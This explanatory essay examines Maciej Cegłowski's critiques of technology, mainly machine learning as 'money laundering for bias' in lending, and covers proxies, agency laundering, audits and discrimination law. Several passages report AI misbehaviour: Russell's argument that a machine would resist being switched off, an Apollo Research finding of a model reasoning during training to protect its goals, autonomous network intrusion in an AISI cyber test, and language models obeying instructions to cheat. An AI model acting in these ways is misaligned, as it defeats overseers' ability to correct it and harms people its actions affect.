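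AI drug discovery has not yet settled the question. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the FDA, the US regulator. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs, is a better test because generative AI suggested both the target protein and the molecule that blocks it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the top dose and fell by 20 milliliters on the placebo. A trial with about 320 patients began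 in September 2026 and should report in 2029.

AI-discovered drugs pass the first phase of human trials more often than other drugs, but the advantage may not last, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* The first phase mainly tests safety, and only about a third of all drugs pass the second, which tests whether they seem to work. Investors are still optimistic. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, raised $5 billion in November 2026. Dogum (2026) reports the deal in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* but doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. Scannell thinks AI can help where the underlying biology is sound, but he told Lubroth that feeding it data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can ...".

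### What data has achieved without experts

Outside medicine, developments since 2015 have weakened the case for Cegłowski's view that data and algorithms can't replace knowledge of the subject. The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, in the long run, general methods that use more computing power repeatedly outperform programs with human expertise built in. Language models are the obvious example. Their makers train them to predict text without writing in rules of grammar or facts about the world, and the models learn to translate, answer questions and write software.

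The mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with his view. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge contributed some expertise by guiding the model, but Claude did much of the work.

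Mathematics, however, can reasonably be treated as a software problem. Prime numbers don't change when people study them, and a computer can check every step of a proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The gap is roughly where Cegłowski's argument would predict. It may close, since these are first results and the group plans to repeat the tests with better models.

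Data can mislead when nobody who knows the subject looks at it closely. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a system that the medical records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The system used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, a problem a nurse could have spotted. In the tests, it was therefore partly detecting that a doctor suspected an infection.

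Kapoor and colleagues differ from Cegłowski on what to do next. They expect AI to transform society, at a pace set mainly by people and organizations. They take the slowness of clinical trials as a starting point and ask how regulators could make testing faster. Cegłowski wants politics to restrain technology, and says much less about institutions that should change because of it.

### Superintelligence and the "fake problems"

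In Berkeley, Cegłowski traced two more obsessions to the wish for control. Technologists can't accept that they will die, so Google's venture fund pays for research into immortality. They also fear losing control, so they worry about superintelligence or, like Elon Musk, believe that we live in a simulation, where the programmer has become part of the program. He called these "fake problems" that occupy technologists while they create real ones, above all surveillance.

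This may explain why programmers find the idea of superintelligence gripping, but people can have bad motives for believing something true. Cegłowski argued against the idea itself later that year in his talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". The usual case for worry is that AI will begin to improve itself at a growing pace, that this will produce a superintelligence, and that its goals will conflict with human survival. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines this case critically.

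Later critics share Cegłowski's impatience. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such language misdirects public concern. Safety fears had dominated discussion of AI in the month before Sinha wrote, following a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", a much plainer fantasy of control than any fear of the technology. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics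 share a belief in an all-powerful superintelligence, and that both neglect the institutions that stand in its way.

Stuart Russell, who sat beside Cegłowski on the Berkeley panel, has long argued that present and future risks are both real and have a common cause. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he explains that engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and that people are bad at stating everything they care about. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, and a more capable machine will do so more thoroughly. It would also resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving its objective. Russell's present-day example is social media, where algorithms that maximize clicks may learn to change people's opinions to make their clicks easier to predict.

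The planners in Cegłowski's nail factory similarly ask for the wrong thing and get exactly what they asked for. He took the story as a warning about measuring people, while Russell fears the same failure in a machine that its owners can't correct the following year. Anyone who accepts the lesson of the nail factory has a reason to take Russell seriously, even if they doubt that such a machine is possible.

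In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. The researchers had no obvious wish to prove the warnings of catastrophe right. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes calling the feared catastrophe "sci-fi doom". Gilardi concluded, in a University of Zurich report on the study, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

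Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to distract them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action.

But Cegłowski was talking about technologists. A researcher can worry about both superintelligence and personal data, but a year of full-time work on the first leaves no time that year for securing the second. A test of his claim would have to track researchers' time and funders' money, and the survey experiments measured neither. Lawmakers, at least, have addressed both subjects. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts biometric surveillance and sets safety rules for the most powerful models.

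The word "fake" was much easier to defend in 2016 than it is now. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research found that a model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

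These results show that researchers can now study two parts of the feared scenario, hacking without human help and the protection of goals, in existing systems. None of these models is a superintelligence, and neither result shows that one would destroy humanity. Cegłowski asked technologists to start with the problems in front of them, and by 2026 those problems included both of these behaviors.

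## Machine learning as "money laundering for bias"

Cegłowski made two accusations when he called machine learning "money laundering for bias". The first is that a model can make existing unfairness look neutral, even if nobody intends it to. A model fitted to a company's past decisions repeats whatever was unfair in them, but the result looks like arithmetic. This is the main sense in "The Moral Economy of Tech". In the text on Idle Words, he said that the mathematics gives the status quo "the aura of logical inevitability". The second accusation is that a company can deliberately use a model to get around a law. He told the Senate in 2019 that Silicon Valley uses machine learning to escape limits on discrimination in lending, much as it uses cryptocurrency to escape banking rules.

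Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a well-known case of the first kind. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the model scored job applications and marked down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the tool and said it had never used it. Nobody has shown that anyone at the company wanted to exclude women. Money laundering is deliberate, so Cegłowski's comparison fits evasion better than it fits a case like Amazon's, where old records and too little attention were enough to produce the bias.

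Cegłowski overstated the problem of unintended bias in his written testimony, also on Idle Words, when he said that a model will reflect the biases in its training data whether or not anyone tries to remove them. Developers can often reduce a bias once they have identified and measured it, for example by training the model to keep the gap between two groups below a set limit. This may make the model somewhat less accurate.

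### The lender and the proxy

Senator Brown asked Cegłowski to explain the phrase. According to the hearing record, he imagined wanting to lend to women in their thirties only if they had no children and were not going to have any. The law forbids this, but a model trained on enough data could pick out those women without using any protected category, and then, he said, "my hands are clean if I do it in a clever enough way". The example is a good one because federal equal credit rules specifically forbid lenders to rely on assumptions about how likely someone is to have children.

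Such a model works through proxies, which are permitted data that reveal forbidden data. In his testimony, Cegłowski compared this to working out the shape of a missing jigsaw piece from the pieces around it. He imagined an algorithm that infers an anxiety disorder from someone's online purchases, and asked whether medical privacy law would protect the inference as it protects a diagnosis. Tene and Polonetsky (2017), in *Taming the Golem*, quote the computer scientist Moritz Hardt on why "fairness through unawareness" fails. Deleting a sensitive attribute achieves little if a combination of other attributes can stand in for it.

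Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and half of them belong to a protected group. The lender doesn't ask about group membership, but its model flags certain shopping habits, and the lender refuses everyone with a flag. If 400 of the 500 group members and 50 of the 500 other applicants have those habits, the lender refuses 80% of the group and 10% of everyone else.

| | Applicants | Flagged and refused | Approved | Approval rate |
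|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 500 | 50 | 450 | 90% |

The flag sorts 850 of the 1,000 applicants correctly by group, although the lender has no record of who belongs to the group. Its mistakes even help the lender, which can cite the 100 members it approved and the 50 outsiders it refused as evidence that it treats everyone alike.

These figures fit both of Cegłowski's accusations. The lender may have searched for a flag that would keep the group out, or the model may have learned the flag from earlier loan officers who disliked the group. The same people go without loans either way, and we can't tell from the approval rates which happened.

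### Masking and agency laundering

In a 2016 law review article, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst used the term "masking" for cases where someone intends to discriminate and hides that intention behind a data-mining system. A lender is masking if it searches for a flag that excludes the group, but not if its model learned the flag from old decisions, though the model still launders the old loan officers' bias.

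Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, quote Cegłowski's remark and object that he doesn't spell out what laundering is or why it is wrong. They think that what people launder is their own agency, meaning their part in a decision for which they should answer. In their definition, people do this when:

1. they are morally responsible for some matter;
2. they give a process, person or machine a part in causing what happens;
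3. they present it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or relevant;
4. this obscures how far they caused the result themselves; and
5. they therefore fail to account properly for what happened.

In their first example, which doesn't involve a computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, so she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows agree with her. When colleagues complain, she says the committee decided.

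Rubel and colleagues think a Houston school district did something similar with software. It dismissed teachers based on scores that a program called EVAAS calculated from their students' test results. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is not the same as measuring a teacher's contribution to that progress. But they don't think the Wisconsin courts did this in the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had consulted a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The judge gave independent reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

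Agency laundering covers more than bias, since the Houston teachers had a grievance whether or not the scores disadvantaged any protected group. But it doesn't cover everything that worried Cegłowski. If the lender in the example published its approval rates and openly defended the flag, it would not be laundering agency, but 400 members of the group would still go without loans.

The definition is most useful against the excuse that a model is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen what it would do. Some philosophers believe that machine learning can leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control to be at fault. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but they point out that a manufacturer may be laundering its agency if it sells a poorly tested product and then claims there is a gap. Companies could selectively quote Cegłowski's emphasis on opacity to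 support this excuse.

### Whether people blame an algorithm less

An algorithm can launder bias only if people judge a biased result differently when it comes from an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues tested this by telling participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its initial screening rated them poorly. Some participants read that a human recruiter had done the screening, and others that an algorithm had. Among 770 people, average outrage on a scale from 0 to 100 was 73 for the recruiter and 61 for the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference. In a later study, outrage at the algorithm was as high as at a human when participants read that a company known for sexism had programmed the algorithm.

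Ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the leniency. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, the difference was greatest for those who said they knew most about AI. The targets of a decision may be lenient too. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that they react less negatively to an unfavorable decision when it comes from AI, because they consider it fairer.

Using an algorithm does less to shield the company itself from blame. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at a company that used either an algorithm or a human recruiter. Even before any mention of discrimination, outrage was higher at the company with the algorithm, at 24 against 11. After participants learned that the company discriminated, the scores were 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human recruiter, a difference that could be due to chance. In another study, participants compared two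 discriminating companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54 against 60.

The researchers also asked 225 men whether they would hold a company legally liable for intentional discrimination. Support for liability averaged 67 when a recruiter had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. Some of this difference may reflect sound legal reasoning, because the participants had read that the law required proof of intent. It still suggests that a company accused of masking would benefit from being able to blame an algorithm.

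In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who delegate a task to a machine. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75% asked for honesty if they had to write explicit rules, about 50% chose honest data if they had to select its training data, and about 15% chose full accuracy if they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

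The training condition comes closest to Cegłowski's lender, who never has to write down the forbidden rule. The result for the dial is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and people choosing at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls, while lenders have more to gain from cheating but also more to lose if regulators catch them.

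In further experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for either a person or a language model. In the die game, they weren't clearly more likely to ask a model to cheat than to ask a person, and in a similar game about taxes they were only slightly more likely to. But when given instructions to cheat fully, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. The language models, all now old, obeyed about 60% to 95%. Cegłowski didn't make this point, but it strengthens his case about evasion, because a lender who wants to break the law through loan officers needs their cooperation, and some will refuse.

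### Checking the model

Anyone judging a model should also ask what it would replace, which in lending is usually a loan officer who may be biased too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms would make discrimination far easier to detect, under suitable legal requirements. They point out that courts often can't find out whether a person has discriminated, because people can give vague or false reasons for a decision and may not know their real ones.

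One of the economists, Sendhil Mullainathan, knew the difficulty from experience. To measure racial bias in hiring, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers thousands of invented résumés, identical in quality but with different names. Those with typically white names received 50% more replies. An auditor with access to a hiring model could run the same test in minutes and repeat it after every change.

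In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues call the belief that algorithms are objective naive and even dangerous. They attribute the weakness to the people who choose what a model should predict, which data it may consider and which examples it learns from. But people have to make these choices explicitly, so a regulator can require a record of them. In the lending example, the record might show that someone had tried 20 flags and kept the one that shut out the protected group, which would be good evidence of masking.

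Cegłowski told Brown that nobody can look inside a model and explain how it works. The audit in the example doesn't require that. An auditor who knows each applicant's group and loan decision can calculate the approval rates of 20% and 90%. The lower rate is 22% of the higher one, and American employment regulators have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The auditor could calculate the same rates for human loan officers, but the officers couldn't forget one fact and decide all 1,000 cases again. With a model, the auditor can remove the flag, retrain the model if necessary, and see how many of the 400 people would now get loans.

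The lender may reply that flagged applicants are less likely to repay. Nobody can check this from the lender's own records, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. To test the claim, the lender would have to approve some flagged applicants at random and see whether they repaid. A recorded algorithm also helps only those with the power to examine and correct it. The Houston district told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district and other teachers' scores might change.

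Cegłowski's position is closer to this reply than the phrase "money laundering for bias" suggests. He told the Senate that regulation should cover both what data companies collect and how they use data and trained models, and that this would require far more visibility into the companies. Kleinberg and colleagues' optimism also depends on legal safeguards. The main difference is that they expect a properly regulated algorithm to improve on human judgment, while he mostly describes what happens without regulation.

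### Knowing who belongs to the group

An audit would need to know which applicants belong to the protected group, which the lender in the example never recorded. Cegłowski's first advice to companies is not to collect data at all. If the lender follows that advice only for group membership, the flag still works, but nobody can calculate the two approval rates.

American law contains the same conflict. Most mortgage lenders must ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination, while lenders of most other kinds generally may not ask. To check those other lenders, regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, which are themselves proxies. In Europe, as Peter Chase explained at the Senate hearing, the GDPR forbids companies to process information such as racial origin or health unless one of ten exceptions applies.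 The EU's AI Act also permits companies, in narrow circumstances, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but they must delete it afterwards.

Cegłowski's proposals leave room for such an audit. His 90-day limit on behavioral data wouldn't apply to what applicants deliberately state about themselves on a form. An audit can also use a sample, as he recommends for data in general. If 50 people from each half of the example disclosed their group, an auditor would expect to find about 10 approvals among the members and 45 among the others, far too large a gap to blame on chance. Subtler discrimination would take more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 85% and 90%, the auditor would need nearly 700 people from each group. An independent body could hold their answers so that the lender never saw them.

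The 90-day limit would cause more trouble for the rest of the audit. If the lender deleted its applicants' shopping records after three months, nobody could rerun last year's decisions, and the records could be gone before a borrower defaulted, which may take years. Governments fight actual money laundering by making banks identify their customers and keep the records for years. Fighting bias laundering may similarly require lenders to keep some data that Cegłowski would prefer them to delete.

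### Democratic control and the law

Cegłowski's remedy is to apply rules made by elected representatives to software too. He calls for democratic control in the Berkeley talk, and in his Senate testimony he argues more specifically that new companies in health, finance and banking should follow the same rules as their established competitors, including those against discrimination in lending.

Tene and Polonetsky also want elected lawmakers to settle such questions, but they worry about well-meaning engineers as well as evasive companies. If a company secretly adjusts a lawful model to produce results it considers fairer, it replaces the public's values with its own and may hide an inequality that voters should see. They would let companies make such adjustments openly, and they want lawmakers to change the law if it doesn't correct the inequality.

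American law has two doctrines that roughly match Cegłowski's two accusations. The ban on disparate treatment covers deliberate discrimination, including through a proxy. Disparate impact covers a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group much more than others without good reason, regardless of intent. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, proposed to remove disparate impact from its equal credit rules. Under the proposal, a lender who deliberately chose the flag in the example would still break the equal credit law, but a lender whose model had learned it from old decisions would not. An applicant would therefore have to prove intent, which a model helps to conceal.

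The proposal followed President Trump's order telling federal agencies to abandon disparate impact wherever they could. This is awkward for Cegłowski's remedy, because an elected government was loosening the rule he wanted to apply to software. People can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2015. States can also act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included a failure to test its AI lending model for disparate impact.

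In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law requiring companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, including those about loans, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then moved to replace this duty with lighter ones, such as telling people about automated decisions and offering human review.

The EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Companies that supply such systems will have to examine their training data for bias, build in record-keeping and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027.

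The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In 2019 Cegłowski wondered whether a company could avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on the algorithm's decisions. The EU's highest court gave a partial answer in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.
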